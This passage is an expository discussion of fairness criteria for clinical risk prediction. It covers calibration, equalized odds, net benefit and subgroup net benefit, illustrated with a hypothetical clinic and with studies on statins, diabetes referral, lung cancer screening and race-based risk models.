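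A fairness correction can fail at a new hospital even if the scores remain accurate. Suppose a second clinic adopts the original clinic's equal opportunity rule, which equalized sensitivity at the original clinic by treating only 80 of every 300 group A patients whose risk is 25%. If both groups at the second clinic have the same risks as the first clinic's group B, sensitivity would be 60% in B but only 31% in A. A single 20% threshold would have given 60% in both groups, so the correction would cause the gap.

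Maity and colleagues assume that each group's error stays the same, so their results do not cover this case. Hospitals differ in their equipment, their patients and the way they record diagnoses. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fairboard* that fairness corrections that work on data like the training data can fail in outside populations. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* examined this problem for medical images. A hospital therefore has to test the gap on its own patients, even if the model did well elsewhere.

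### Telling a removable gap from a real difference

An analyst who finds a gap in error rates should first check calibration in each group and correct any miscalibrated scores. If a gap remains, the groups may really differ in risk, or the model may have less information about one of them. Further checks can help tell these explanations apart.

| Possible cause | Check | Sign that the gap is at least partly removable |
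|---|---|---|
| Faulty labels | Experts review a random sample from each group, or the analyst compares scores with a second outcome | Label errors, or outcomes at the same score, differ between groups |
| Too few patients | Train the model on more and more patients from the group | The group's error is still falling when the data run out |
| Weak predictors | Compare each measurement with a more reliable test | The measurement is less accurate in one group |
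| A new hospital | Refit the scores to local data | The gap shrinks |

Checking for a better label can take little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels, using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. The method identified the label with the least bias, but it can only compare outcomes that have already been recorded.

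If a gap remains after all these checks, it is more likely to reflect a real difference in risk or difficulty. Ruffle and colleagues tested 18 models that outline brain tumors on scans from 648 patients. Depending on the measure, differences between patients accounted for 31% to 72% of the variation in performance, and differences between models for only 4% to 22%. The type and grade of the tumor and the extent of surgery were strong predictors of accuracy, so some tumors seem to be harder to outline. But all the models came from the same series of competitions. If they learned from similar scans, a type of tumor that was rare in those scans would be difficult for all of them, and more data might still help.

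*The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) explains that many different causal models could have produced the same dataset, so choosing between them requires experiments, expert knowledge or further assumptions. For example, the clinic's records for group B show 50 cases of illness in 1,000 people. The records would be the same whether only 50 people were ill and all were recorded, or 100 were ill and doctors had missed half of them at random. A model would produce the same scores in both cases, but the 160 people with a score of 12.5% should get treatment only in the second. To find out which is true, the clinic could test a random sample of the people in B recorded as healthy. If doctors have missed half the illness, about one in 19 of those tested will be ill.

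## Measuring the cost of parity in benefit to patients

Even with accurate data, the estimated loss from parity depends on how the analyst measures it. Many fairness experiments use the model's accuracy, which gives the wrong estimate for the original clinic.

| Rule | A: correct decisions | A: benefit per 1,000 | B: correct decisions | B: benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 20% threshold | 65% | 93.75 | 82% | 25 |
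| Equal opportunity, group known | 76% | 80 | 82% | 25 |
| Equalized odds, group known | 80% | 75 | 83.75% | 21.9 |
| Treat nobody | 80% | 0 | 90% | 0 |

Equalized odds reduces the benefit to patients in both groups, even though it makes the groups' error rates equal and raises the share of correct decisions in each.

Accuracy is a poor measure of patient benefit because it gives a needless treatment the same weight as a missed case. Most people in both groups are well, so a rule can often become more accurate by treating fewer people. When 75 ill people and 225 well people in group A lose their treatment under equalized odds, the number of correct decisions rises by 150. But the clinic considers four needless treatments as bad as one missed case, so by its weighting the change is a net loss equivalent to 18.75 missed cases.

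### From four outcomes to one threshold

The exchange rate of four to one comes from the values of the four possible outcomes. Let *U*(TP) be the value, or utility, of treating an ill person, *U*(FN) of leaving an ill person untreated, *U*(FP) of treating a well person, and *U*(TN) of leaving a well person alone. For a patient with risk *r*, the expected values of the two choices are

treat: *r* × *U*(TP) + (1 − *r*) × *U*(FP)

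don't treat: *r* × *U*(FN) + (1 − *r*) × *U*(TN)

Only two differences matter. Treatment helps an ill person by *b* = *U*(TP) − *U*(FN) and harms a well person by *h* = *U*(TN) − *U*(FP). Treatment is worthwhile if *r* × *b* is greater than (1 − *r*) × *h*. At the best threshold *t* the two are equal, so

*t*/(1 − *t*) = *h*/*b*, or *t* = *h*/(*b* + *h*)

In the clinic, *b* is four times *h*, so the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, trace the formula for this threshold to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer, and illustrate it with colorectal cancer. They assign a utility of 0 to leaving a well person alone and −1 to performing the procedure on a well person, because it risks bleeding or a perforated colon. A missed cancer has a utility of −100, and a cancer found early has −11. The benefit of finding a cancer early is the difference,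 89, and the harm of an unnecessary procedure is 1, so the threshold is 1/90, or about 1.1%.

The same two differences give the total value of a rule. Compared with treating nobody, each true positive adds *b* and each false positive subtracts *h*. Setting *b* to 1, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains, makes *h* equal to *t*/(1 − *t*). The net benefit for *n* patients is then

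net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *t*/(1 − *t*)

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. For group A under the original rule, this is 0.175 − 0.325 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.094. The rule is worth as much to group A as treating 94 ill people in every 1,000 without a single needless treatment. Equalized odds costs group A the equivalent of about 19 treated cases per 1,000, and group B about 3.

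Accuracy is a special case of the same formula. At a threshold of 50%, the weight *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1, so accuracy equals net benefit plus the share of people who are well. A researcher who reports accuracy therefore assumes, usually without saying so, that nobody with a risk below 50% should get the treatment.

### Decision curves

Doctors may disagree about the right threshold, so decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. Each threshold determines both whom the model flags and how much weight a false positive carries. The plot usually includes the two policies that need no model: treating everybody, and treating nobody, which always has a net benefit of zero.

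For the clinic, the curves pass through these points (per 1,000 people):

| Decision threshold | A: use the model | A: treat everybody | B: use the model | B: treat everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 167 | 167 | 63 | 63 |
| 10% | 139 | 111 | 44 | 0 |
| 20% | 94 | 0 | 25 | −125 |
| 30% | 57 | −143 | 11 | −286 |

At 4% the model adds nothing, because everyone's score is above the threshold. At 10% it adds 28 to group A and 44 to group B; treating everybody is already a reasonable policy in group A but not in group B. Rothblum and Yona call the gain over the better of the two simple policies the model's clinical utility. If that gain is negative at some threshold, the model is clinically harmful there, even if its AUROC is high.

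### Why one threshold suits every group

The formula for the best threshold contains the benefit and harm of treatment, but not prevalence, group membership or the groups' error rates. If *b* and *h* are the same in both groups, so is *t*. If the scores are also calibrated in each group, a person in B with a score of 25% has the same expected gain from treatment as a person in A with that score. Rothblum and Yona prove that, for a perfectly calibrated model, no other threshold gives more net benefit.

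Miscalibration unintentionally changes the level of risk at which patients are treated. A 2022 simulation by Pfohl and colleagues shows this with three groups whose scores have the same distribution, with a mean of 25%. The utilities imply a treatment threshold of 20% risk. A score of *s* corresponds to a risk of *s* in the first group, 2*s* − *s*² in the second and *s*² in the third.

| | Accurate scores | Scores too low | Scores too high |
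|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk at a score of 20% | 20% | 36% | 4% |
| Score at which treatment becomes worthwhile | 20% | 10.6% | 44.7% |

A clinic that applied a 20% threshold to everyone would satisfy demographic parity, because it would treat the same share of each group. But it would refuse treatment to people with a 30% risk in the group whose scores are too low, and treat people with a 5% risk in the group whose scores are too high. After recalibration, 20% is the best threshold for all three groups.

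Scores that satisfy equalized odds at every threshold have a similar problem whenever prevalence differs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person with score *s* is ill are

odds at score *s* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × P(*s* | ill)/P(*s* | well)

Equalized odds makes the likelihood ratio at each score the same in every group, so the odds of the outcome at a given score differ between groups by the ratio of their prevalence odds. In the clinic, the prevalence odds are 1 to 4 in group A and 1 to 9 in group B. If a shared cutoff corresponds to a 20% risk in A, it corresponds to a 10% risk in B. People in B with risks between 10% and 20% would then get a treatment that does them more harm than good.

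A model can also be well calibrated for most patients and still harm a particular group. Rothblum and Yona tested this with records of 2,159 patients from two trials of a drug for traumatic brain injury. Of these patients, 23% died within six months. They trained a model to predict death without data on which patients had a lack of oxygen (hypoxia) before or at admission. The scores were much less well calibrated for the patients with hypoxia. At some thresholds, using the model for these patients was worse than using no model.

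Recalibration is the natural remedy, but a hospital may not have enough data from the group. For that case, Rothblum and Yona calculate the threshold that minimizes the worst possible loss when the scores may be wrong by a given amount. This threshold differs from the usual one only when the usual one is close to 0% or 100%. For example, if the best threshold for accurate scores is 4% and any score may be off by up to five percentage points, the safer choice is 3%. At a 4% threshold, a missed case counts as 24 times as bad as a needless treatment, so treating too many people is the less serious mistake. Adjusting thresholds this way effectively eliminated the harm to patients with hypoxia, but assuming a large error reduced net benefit when the model had plenty of training data.

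### When groups need different thresholds

Suppose the treatment works only half as well in group B. Then *b* falls from 4 to 2 while *h* stays at 1, and group B's best threshold rises to one third. Treating the 160 people in group B with a 25% risk would give 40 of them a benefit of 2 each and the other 120 a harm of 1 each, for a net loss of 40. A shared 20% threshold would therefore harm group B. Raising the group's threshold to one third would avoid this loss, though it would widen the gap in treatment rates.

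Khan and Eaton summarize the 2026 US cholesterol guideline in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. They report that cholesterol-lowering drugs have shown a benefit even at lower levels of cardiovascular risk in people aged 40 and over who have diabetes, HIV or chronic kidney disease of stage 3 or higher. A single risk threshold for everyone would leave some of these people without a useful treatment.

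Preferences can have the same effect as a weaker treatment. A patient who minds the side effects twice as much as the average patient also has a threshold of one third. Preferences differ from patient to patient, so doctors can often ask about them instead of setting thresholds by race or sex. Pfohl and colleagues think their analysis could allow for the preferences of groups or individual patients.

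A clinic with too few places can't always use the clinically best threshold, as *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) points out. Label bias also distorts net benefit as well as accuracy.

### Recalibration against equalized odds for statins

Statins, which lower cholesterol, have been the main test case for these ideas, because US guidelines tie the treatment to a risk score. Under the 2019 guidelines, doctors were to consider a statin for patients whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke was above 7.5%, and a high-intensity statin for those whose risk was above 20%. Doctors estimated the risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations, which had separate versions for Black women, white women, Black men and white men.

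Researchers at Stanford compared two ways of making such a model fairer across four groups: Black women, Black men, non-Black women and non-Black men. They used data from six long-running US heart studies on 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 with no history of cardiovascular disease. An ordinary model used race and sex along with the usual risk factors. A second version recalibrated its scores separately in each group, and a third was trained with a penalty for differences between the groups' error rates at the 7.5% and 20% risk thresholds. The researchers tried four strengths of the penalty and concentrated on the one that narrowed the gaps most.

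For each version they estimated the real risk of people whose score was exactly at a guideline threshold.

| | Ordinary model | Recalibrated by group | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk at a score of 7.5% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Real risk at a score of 20% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 43.6% |

The penalty partly achieved its aim, reducing the standard deviation of the four false positive rates at the 7.5% threshold from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. But a doctor following the guideline with this model would consider statins for patients with a 5% risk and might not consider high-intensity treatment for patients with a 40% risk. The 40% figure is uncertain, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the real risk at a score of 20% (about 33% to 54%) is far above 20%.

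AUROC fell only from 0.827 to 0.822, so the equalized odds model ranked patients almost as well as before. The harm came from a change in the actual risk that its scores corresponded to at the thresholds. Reporting only AUROC and the gaps in error rates would have made the model look successful.

Recalibration made the error rates less equal. At the 7.5% threshold, the standard deviation of the false negative rates across groups rose from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points, although the scores near that threshold had become more accurate for every group. An auditor looking for equal error rates would have rejected the recalibrated model, even though it fit the guideline better.

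Recalibration didn't work everywhere, however. Black men with a score of 20% had a real risk of about 17% under the ordinary model and about 27% after recalibration. The recalibration data covered only 2,562 people, few of them at high risk, so the correction for a single group at this level was probably mostly noise. The researchers suggest leaving a model alone if its calibration at the relevant threshold is already acceptable.

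The analysis assumes that the guideline's thresholds are correct. The committee that chose 7.5% in 2013 compared the number of people a doctor must treat to prevent one cardiovascular event with the number who must take the drug to cause one extra case of diabetes. It said that a heart attack or stroke is worse than diabetes, but not by how much. If the two were equally bad, the break-even risk would be about 2.5% for moderate doses and 6% for high doses. The committee therefore set the 7.5% threshold by expert judgment, not by a calculation like the one above. If the best threshold is lower, giving statins to people with a 4.2% risk does less harm than the comparison implies, or none, but the distortion at 20% would still be serious.

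### Fairness penalties in 5.8 million patients

Pfohl and colleagues measured net benefit directly, on a much larger scale. They used insurance records of 5.8 million people aged 40 to 75 with no cardiovascular disease and no previous statin prescription. The outcome was a heart attack, a stroke or fatal coronary disease within ten years.

The outcome is unknown for about 82% of these people, because they left their insurer, died or started taking statins before the ten years ended. The analysis gives extra weight to similar people whose outcomes are known. This works only if, among people with similar records, those who drop out have the same risk as those who remain. That is a strong assumption if doctors prescribe statins based on something the records don't show.

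The estimated ten-year risk differed widely between groups, so unequal error rates were likely from the start:

| Group | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|
| Asian | 8.3% |
| Hispanic | 10.4% |
| White | 11.0% |
| Black | 13.6% |
| Women / men | 10.5% / 12.0% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 18.5% |
| Type 2 / type 1 diabetes | 20% / 24% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 25.3% |

To express net benefit in events prevented, Pfohl and colleagues assumed that a statin reduces everybody's risk by the same proportion *k*, and that its harm is the same for everyone who takes it. A person with risk *r* then gains *kr* from treatment. At the best threshold the gain equals the harm, so the harm must be *kt*. Their formula simplifies to

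net benefit = *k* × (share treated who would otherwise have an event − *t* × share treated)

This is the ordinary net benefit multiplied by *k*(1 − *t*), so at a given threshold both versions rank the models in the same order.

They estimated *k* from evidence on cholesterol. Trials suggest that lowering LDL ("bad") cholesterol by 1 mmol/L cuts the risk by 22%, and a moderate statin lowers LDL by about 43%. The average in their data was 3.01 mmol/L, which gives

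*k* = 1 − (1 − 0.22)^(3.01 × 0.43) = 27.5%

At a risk of 7.5%, a statin would reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points, so doctors would have to treat about 48 people to prevent one heart attack or stroke. A 7.5% treatment threshold implies that treating about 48 people does as much total harm as one heart attack or stroke. A 20% threshold implies that treating about 18 people does that much harm.

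Pfohl and colleagues found almost no relationship between LDL and the risk score, which supports using one value of *k* at every level of risk but doesn't show that *k* is the same in every group. In a group with an average LDL of 2.5 mmol/L, the same calculation gives a *k* of 23.4%, and the best threshold rises from 7.5% to 8.8%. A difference of that size would matter for some patients but wouldn't justify equalizing error rates.

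Their first experiment compared ordinary training on everybody with separate models for each group, penalties for differences between groups in AUROC or in log loss (a measure of how well the scores fit the outcomes), and worst-group training with GroupDRO. Ordinary training usually gave every group its highest AUROC. Separate models came close in the larger groups. The penalties and the worst-group methods never raised a group's AUROC and typically lowered it substantially.

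Separate models and worst-group training based on AUROC sometimes produced slightly more net benefit for particular groups than ordinary training did at the 7.5% or 20% threshold. To find out why, Pfohl and colleagues calculated net benefit after moving each threshold to correct for miscalibration. With that correction, no method gave any group more benefit than ordinary training. The gains had come from better calibration, which a hospital can get more simply by recalibrating the ordinary model.

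The second experiment added an equalized odds penalty and increased its strength in five steps. AUROC fell steadily in every racial and ethnic group, but a weak penalty did little or no harm to net benefit and may have slightly improved it at the 20% threshold. The ordinary model had overestimated risk somewhat, and the weak penalty happened to correct this.

Strong penalties greatly reduced net benefit in every group at both thresholds. They pushed all the scores toward the average risk, so the models overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. If every score were about 11%, every patient would get a statin at the 7.5% threshold and nobody would at the 20% threshold, where the net benefit would be zero. At 7.5%, each group's net benefit would be *k* times the difference between its average risk and the threshold, or about 17 prevented events per 1,000 Black patients and 2 per 1,000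 Asian patients.

Most of the loss came from miscalibration and less from the fall in AUROC. Correcting the thresholds therefore recovered most of the benefit but, as expected, left the error rates at least as unequal as under ordinary training.

The harm would fall on Black patients, although many people would expect a fairness constraint to protect them. Suppose a score satisfied equalized odds exactly, and doctors chose the cutoff at which Asian patients have a 7.5% risk. By the odds formula above, Black patients at the same cutoff would have a risk of about 12.4%, so they would have to be at considerably higher risk than Asian patients to get the same drug.

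Part of the conclusion follows from the study's assumptions. If outcomes are accurate, utilities are equal and the threshold is correct, a well-fitted and calibrated model must perform best. The experiments suggest that ordinary training on real records came close enough to this ideal that the alternatives could improve only calibration. Ordinary training might fall short with less data or a weaker model. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that this kind of analysis doesn't count the benefit that a better-fitting model would have brought.

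The assumption of equal utilities is least convincing for the groups defined by disease, because there is evidence that people with diabetes or kidney disease benefit from statins at lower levels of risk. Nothing in the study suggests that utilities differ enough by race or sex to reverse the result. However, both sets of experiments concern the same drug and had some of the same researchers.

### The new statin thresholds of 2026

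Doctors no longer use the thresholds in these studies. The 2026 guideline replaces the Pooled Cohort Equations with PREVENT equations, which don't use race. According to Khan and Eaton, the guideline considers treatment reasonable from a ten-year risk of 3% and recommends it from 5%, with high-intensity statins from 10%. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026) gives part of the reasoning. In trials, the benefit of statins exceeded the potential harm once the ten-year event rate reached 3%, and the PREVENT equations give risks about 40% to 50% lower than the old equations.

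A patient with an old score of 7.5% would therefore typically have a new score of about 4%. If the new scores are right, the old 7.5% threshold typically corresponded to a risk of about 4%, so the new 5% threshold is slightly stricter even though the number is smaller.

In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) used health survey data from 24,199 adults to estimate how this would affect treatment. Switching equations while keeping the 7.5% threshold would remove 10.4 million people from the group who take statins or should be offered them. Lowering the threshold to 5% would bring back 7.4 million, for a net fall of 3.0 million. If doctors also followed the guideline's weaker recommendations, including a new one for people under 60 with a high 30-year risk, the group would instead grow by 20.8 million.

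| Change in the share taking or recommended statins | Firm recommendation only | Weaker recommendations included |
|---|---|---|
| Black adults | −4.3 points | +6.2 points |
| White adults | −1.5 points | +12.5 points |
| Hispanic adults | −1.1 points | +12.1 points |
| Asian adults | −0.9 points | +11.0 points |
| Men | −4.0 points | +11.7 points |
| Women | +0.6 points | +11.4 points |

Black adults lose the most under the firm recommendation and gain the least under the weaker ones. Diao and colleagues think this is probably because race was removed from the equations. They warn that gaps in treatment may widen, since Black Americans already die more often from cardiovascular disease and are less likely to get the statins that guidelines recommend.

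These figures are counts of recommendations, so we can't tell from them whether Black patients are worse off. If the old equations overestimated their risk, some of those no longer recommended a statin had little to gain from one. But doctors will now leave some people who need the drug untreated if the new equations underestimate that risk. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to compare the new scores with outcomes among Black patients near the 3% and 5% thresholds.

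### Training a model for net benefit

If net benefit is the goal, developers might train models for it directly. Ordinary training rewards accurate scores at every level of risk, but a treatment decision depends only on which side of the threshold a patient falls. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) tested whether focusing training on the threshold produces better decisions.

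Net benefit is hard to train a model on directly because it changes only when somebody's score crosses the threshold. A small adjustment to the model usually moves nobody across, so the training procedure gets no information about whether the adjustment was in the right direction. Gorgels and colleagues replace the jump at the threshold with a smooth curve. They start from an ordinary model, continue training it with this curve, and make the curve steeper in stages until it resembles the original jump.

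On data from the Framingham heart study, the method did not help. Of 3,781 people, 630 developed coronary heart disease within 15 years. With logistic regression, a simple and widely used type of model, net benefit at the 20% threshold was 0.048 after the new training and 0.052 after ordinary training. Net benefit was also slightly lower after the new training at the 5% and 10% thresholds.

They also used 44 public datasets from many fields, with one or two thresholds for each. The table gives the average net benefit as a share of prevalence, so a perfect model would score 1. It leaves out cases in which logistic regression was almost useless or almost perfect.

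| Type of model | Ordinary training | Training for net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.5669 | 0.5765 |
| Generalized additive model (allows curved relationships) | 0.5921 | 0.5625 |
| XGBoost (combines many decision trees) | 0.6745 | 0.6723 to 0.6735 |

Only logistic regression gained net benefit from the new training, and the 95% confidence interval for its gain just includes zero. The gain was larger on datasets where XGBoost far outperformed logistic regression, which suggests that the method helps when a model is too simple to fit the data everywhere. The new training makes such a model fit better near the threshold and worse elsewhere. The gain disappeared in smaller samples. Choosing a more flexible model raised net benefit far more than changing the goal of training.

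Gorgels and colleagues report no results by patient group, and total net benefit could rise even if one group loses. Suppose a simple model can't distinguish 300 people in group A with a 25% risk from 100 people in group B with a 10% risk. At the clinic's exchange rate, treating them all raises group A's net benefit by 18.75 and lowers group B's by 12.5. The total rises by 6.25, so training for net benefit would favor treating them. Ordinary training would lead to the same decision, because the average risk of the 400 people is just over 21%. The developer would have to calculate net benefit for each group separately to discover the harm to group B.

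## Comparing groups by the benefit they receive

A group's net benefit shows whether a model helps that group, but comparing net benefits doesn't show which group is better off. The clinic's original rule has a net benefit of 94 per 1,000 in group A and 25 in group B, but A has twice as much illness, which gives the treatment more chances to help. If the clinic treated nobody, net benefit would be zero in both groups, although 200 of every 1,000 people in A would be ill and untreated, compared with 100 in B.

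In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues propose a measure called subgroup net benefit, which restores a term for prevalence that ordinary net benefit leaves out.

### Deriving subgroup net benefit

The average value of the four possible outcomes in a group of *n* people is

average value = [TP × *U*(TP) + FP × *U*(FP) + FN × *U*(FN) + TN × *U*(TN)] / *n*

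Every ill person is either a true positive or a false negative, so FN = *pn* − TP. In the same way, TN = (1 − *p*)*n* − FP. Substituting these, and using the best threshold *t* to weigh false positives as before, gives

average value = *U*(TN) − *p* × [*U*(TN) − *U*(FN)] + [*U*(TP) − *U*(FN)] × net benefit

The first term is the value everyone would have if nobody were ill. The second is the loss from the disease if nobody gets treatment, and the third is how much of that loss the clinic's rule recovers. Ordinary net benefit keeps only the third term, because the other two are the same whichever model the clinic uses. That works for choosing a model but not for comparing groups, because the second term differs between them.

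Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues set the value of a well, untreated person to 1 and that of an ill, untreated person to 0. The formula then becomes

subgroup net benefit = 1 − *p* + λ × net benefit

λ = [*U*(TP) − *U*(FN)] / [*U*(TN) − *U*(FN)]

A group scores 1 if the disease harms no one in it, and 0 if everyone in it is ill and untreated. The weight λ is the share of the disease's harm that treatment removes, from 0 for a useless treatment to 1 for a complete cure. In Rothblum and Yona's colorectal cancer example, a missed cancer counts as 100 units of harm and one found early as 11, so λ is 0.89.

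Researchers rarely have such values, so Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest setting λ to the relative risk reduction for a bad event linked to the disease. If the disease kills 10% of untreated patients and 6% of treated patients, λ is 0.4. This assumes that treatment reduces the other harms of the disease by the same proportion on average. Both λ and the threshold can differ between groups.

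With λ at 0.5, the clinic's rules compare as follows (per 1,000 people):

| Rule | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 800 | 900 | 100 |
| One 20% threshold | 846.9 | 912.5 | 65.6 |
| Equal opportunity, group known | 840 | 912.5 | 72.5 |
| Equalized odds, group known | 837.5 | 910.9 | 73.4 |

Group A is worse off, despite its higher sensitivity and higher ordinary net benefit. The original rule narrows the gap by helping A more than B, and the two parity rules undo some of that narrowing. An auditor who compared only sensitivities would have taken treatment away from group A, which has more disease.

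Most of a group's score reflects how common the disease is, which the model can't change, so the useful figure is how much the score differs from what it would be if nobody were treated. The formula also relies on the recorded prevalence. If doctors miss half the illness in a group, the group will look healthier than it is. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't correct for this.

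### What leaving out ethnicity cost in a diabetes model

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested the measure on 477,558 people aged 40 to 70 in UK Biobank, a large British health research database. Their model predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors could refer people with a risk above 15% to a diet and exercise program. They set λ at 0.58 because such a program had reduced new diabetes cases by 58%.

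The table gives subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people.

| Ethnic group | Five-year incidence | No program | Model with ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6.2% | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 4.3% | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 3.2% | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 2.0% | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

For every 10,000 Asian people, the model provides the same benefit as preventing 55 cases of diabetes with no unnecessary referrals. The gap between the Asian and white groups fell from 421 to 373 without making anyone worse off.

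Without ethnicity as an input, the Asian group's score was 32 points lower, at about 9,403 (the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 16 to 49). Leaving out ethnicity therefore removed more than half of the model's benefit for Asian patients. About 94% of the people in the data were white, so the model's predictions mostly reflected how age, weight and family history relate to risk in white people. It underestimated the risk for Asian people, and some whose real risk was above 15% had a predicted risk below 15% and were not referred. The pattern also appears outside Britain. According to a summary from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, Asian Americans are substantially more likely to develop diabetes than white Americans of comparable age and body mass index.

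The model already included deprivation, education, waist size and dozens of other variables, but these did not fully substitute for ethnicity. A more elaborate method trained a separate model for each group, with extra data from similar people in other groups. It did about as well as adding ethnicity to one model.

Comparing net benefit across subgroups doesn't prevent leveling down if people look only at the gap between groups. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap in net benefit between the Asian and white groups, but it harmed both through needless referrals. The white group lost more because fewer of its members were going to develop diabetes.

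### Sharing out too few lung scans

As long as everyone above the threshold can get treatment, helping the worst-off group doesn't reduce the total benefit. The population's subgroup net benefit is the average of the groups' scores, weighted by group size, so a hospital can maximize both the population's score and the worst-off group's score by using the best model for each group.

This changes when places run out. Suppose the original clinic has room for only 340 of its 2,000 patients. It treats the 240 people with a 50% risk and has 100 places left for the 460 people with a 25% risk. The total benefit is the same whoever gets those places, so the clinic could favor group A, which has more disease, without reducing the total. Going further would reduce it, because each place moved from someone in B with a 50% risk to someone in A with a 25% risk takes six times as much benefit from B as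 it gives to A.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined this choice with a model of six-year lung cancer risk in 480,488 people, divided into fifths by the deprivation of the area they lived in. The threshold for a CT scan was 1.5%, and λ was 0.20, an estimate of how much screening reduces deaths from lung cancer. With no limit on scans, the model selected 4.8% of people. Using it raised the figure for the most deprived fifth from 9,933 to 9,938 per 10,000, and the figure for the least deprived fifth from 9,975 to 9,976.

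Including deprivation as a predictor made no meaningful difference here, whereas including ethnicity in the diabetes model did. Smoking history and the other inputs probably already contained most of the relevant information.

They then allowed scans for only 3% or 1% of people and tried different pairs of thresholds, one for the most deprived fifth and one for everyone else. Some pairs are clearly bad, because another pair gives more benefit both in total and to the most deprived fifth. The remaining pairs form a trade-off curve, or Pareto front, along which one of these benefits can rise only if the other falls.

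| Limit on scans | Most deprived fifth: difference between the ends of the curve | Whole population: difference between the ends |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of people | 4.2 per 10,000 | 0.8 per 10,000 |
| 1% of people | 2.8 per 10,000 | 0.7 per 10,000 |

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues describe the differences in total benefit as very small. That is true on average, but the loss looks larger when compared with the most deprived fifth's gain. In a population of 50,000, with 10,000 people in each fifth and a 3% limit, moving from one end of the curve to the other gives the most deprived fifth 4.2 units of benefit and lowers the total by 4. Everyone else therefore loses 8.2 units, or about two for every one that the most deprived gain.

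The first steps along the curve should lose much less benefit than this average, because they move scans between people with nearly equal risks. A health service could therefore favor deprived areas somewhat without losing much benefit. Alternatively, it could avoid the choice by paying for more scans, as Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest.

### How often race changes a decision

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, found that the loss from leaving out race or ethnicity is usually small across a whole population, although the diabetes model might suggest that the damage is always serious.

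They started with established US risk models that use race and made an attribute-blind version of each. For lung cancer, for example, they calculated a person's risk four times, once each as if the person were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and averaged the results, weighting each by that group's share of people with the same other characteristics. The new scores were badly miscalibrated for some groups, underestimating cardiovascular and lung cancer risk in Black people and overestimating breast and lung cancer risk in Asian people.

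The effect on decisions was much smaller. Benefits are per 10,000 people.

| Disease and decision | Threshold | Same advice with or without race | Benefit of the model without race | Added by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease, statins | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer, preventive drugs | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer, CT scan | 2% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

A better score doesn't change treatment for most people, because their risk is too far from the threshold. Those whose treatment does change are usually close to the threshold, where treating and not treating have nearly the same value. On the scale used by Coots and colleagues, treating someone with risk *r* is worth *r* − *t*, where *t* is the threshold. With a threshold of 7.5%, failing to give a statin to a person with a 9% risk loses 0.09 − 0.075 = 0.015, or 1.5% of the value of treating someone who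 would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), an earlier study by the same researchers, also found much better predictions but modest clinical gains.

This is compatible with the large loss for Asian patients in Britain. A population average mostly reflects the majority, whose scores hardly change when race is removed. Asian people made up about 2% of UK Biobank, so even a large loss for them would barely change the average. In the US study, the largest gain for any group was 17 per 10,000.

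Using race matters more when treatment is rationed. If only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12% could get statins, using race would raise the benefit to Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from 533 without it. Under this cutoff, a person with a 13% risk who is wrongly turned away loses a benefit of 0.055, because the cutoff is far above the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Some of the gain would come from white, Asian and Hispanic patients with lower risks losing their priority.

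Coots and colleagues assumed that the original models were right, so using race could not do harm in their comparisons. For cardiovascular disease, the original model was the Pooled Cohort Equations. If these equations overestimated Black patients' risk, using race would have led some of them to receive unnecessary treatment.

### The same records can support either choice

Coots and colleagues also warn that their results might not apply where the recorded difference between groups comes from label bias. The clinic's faulty records show why. Among people with the middle level of symptoms, they list 75 of 300 people in A and 20 of 160 in B as ill. An attribute-aware model gives the two groups scores of 25% and 12.5%, so B's 160 people go untreated. An attribute-blind model gives both groups the combined rate of 20.7% (95 of 460), so everybody is treated.

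| What is true of group B | Change in B's net benefit from using group membership |
|---|---|
| The records are right | +15 per 1,000 |
| Doctors missed half the illness | −10 per 1,000 |

Both rows have the same data and the same two models. If members of group B really are less likely to be ill, using group membership spares them a treatment they don't need. If they only seem less likely to be ill because doctors failed to diagnose them, using it denies them treatment they do need. Group A gets the same treatment in every case.

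Faulty inputs can have the opposite effect from faulty labels. A study by Zink and colleagues looked at family history, which medical records capture less well for some racial groups. If a group's records often omit relatives' cancers, "no family history" is weak evidence of low risk, and a model that includes the patient's race can adjust for that. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* stresses that using race in this way does not imply a biological difference.

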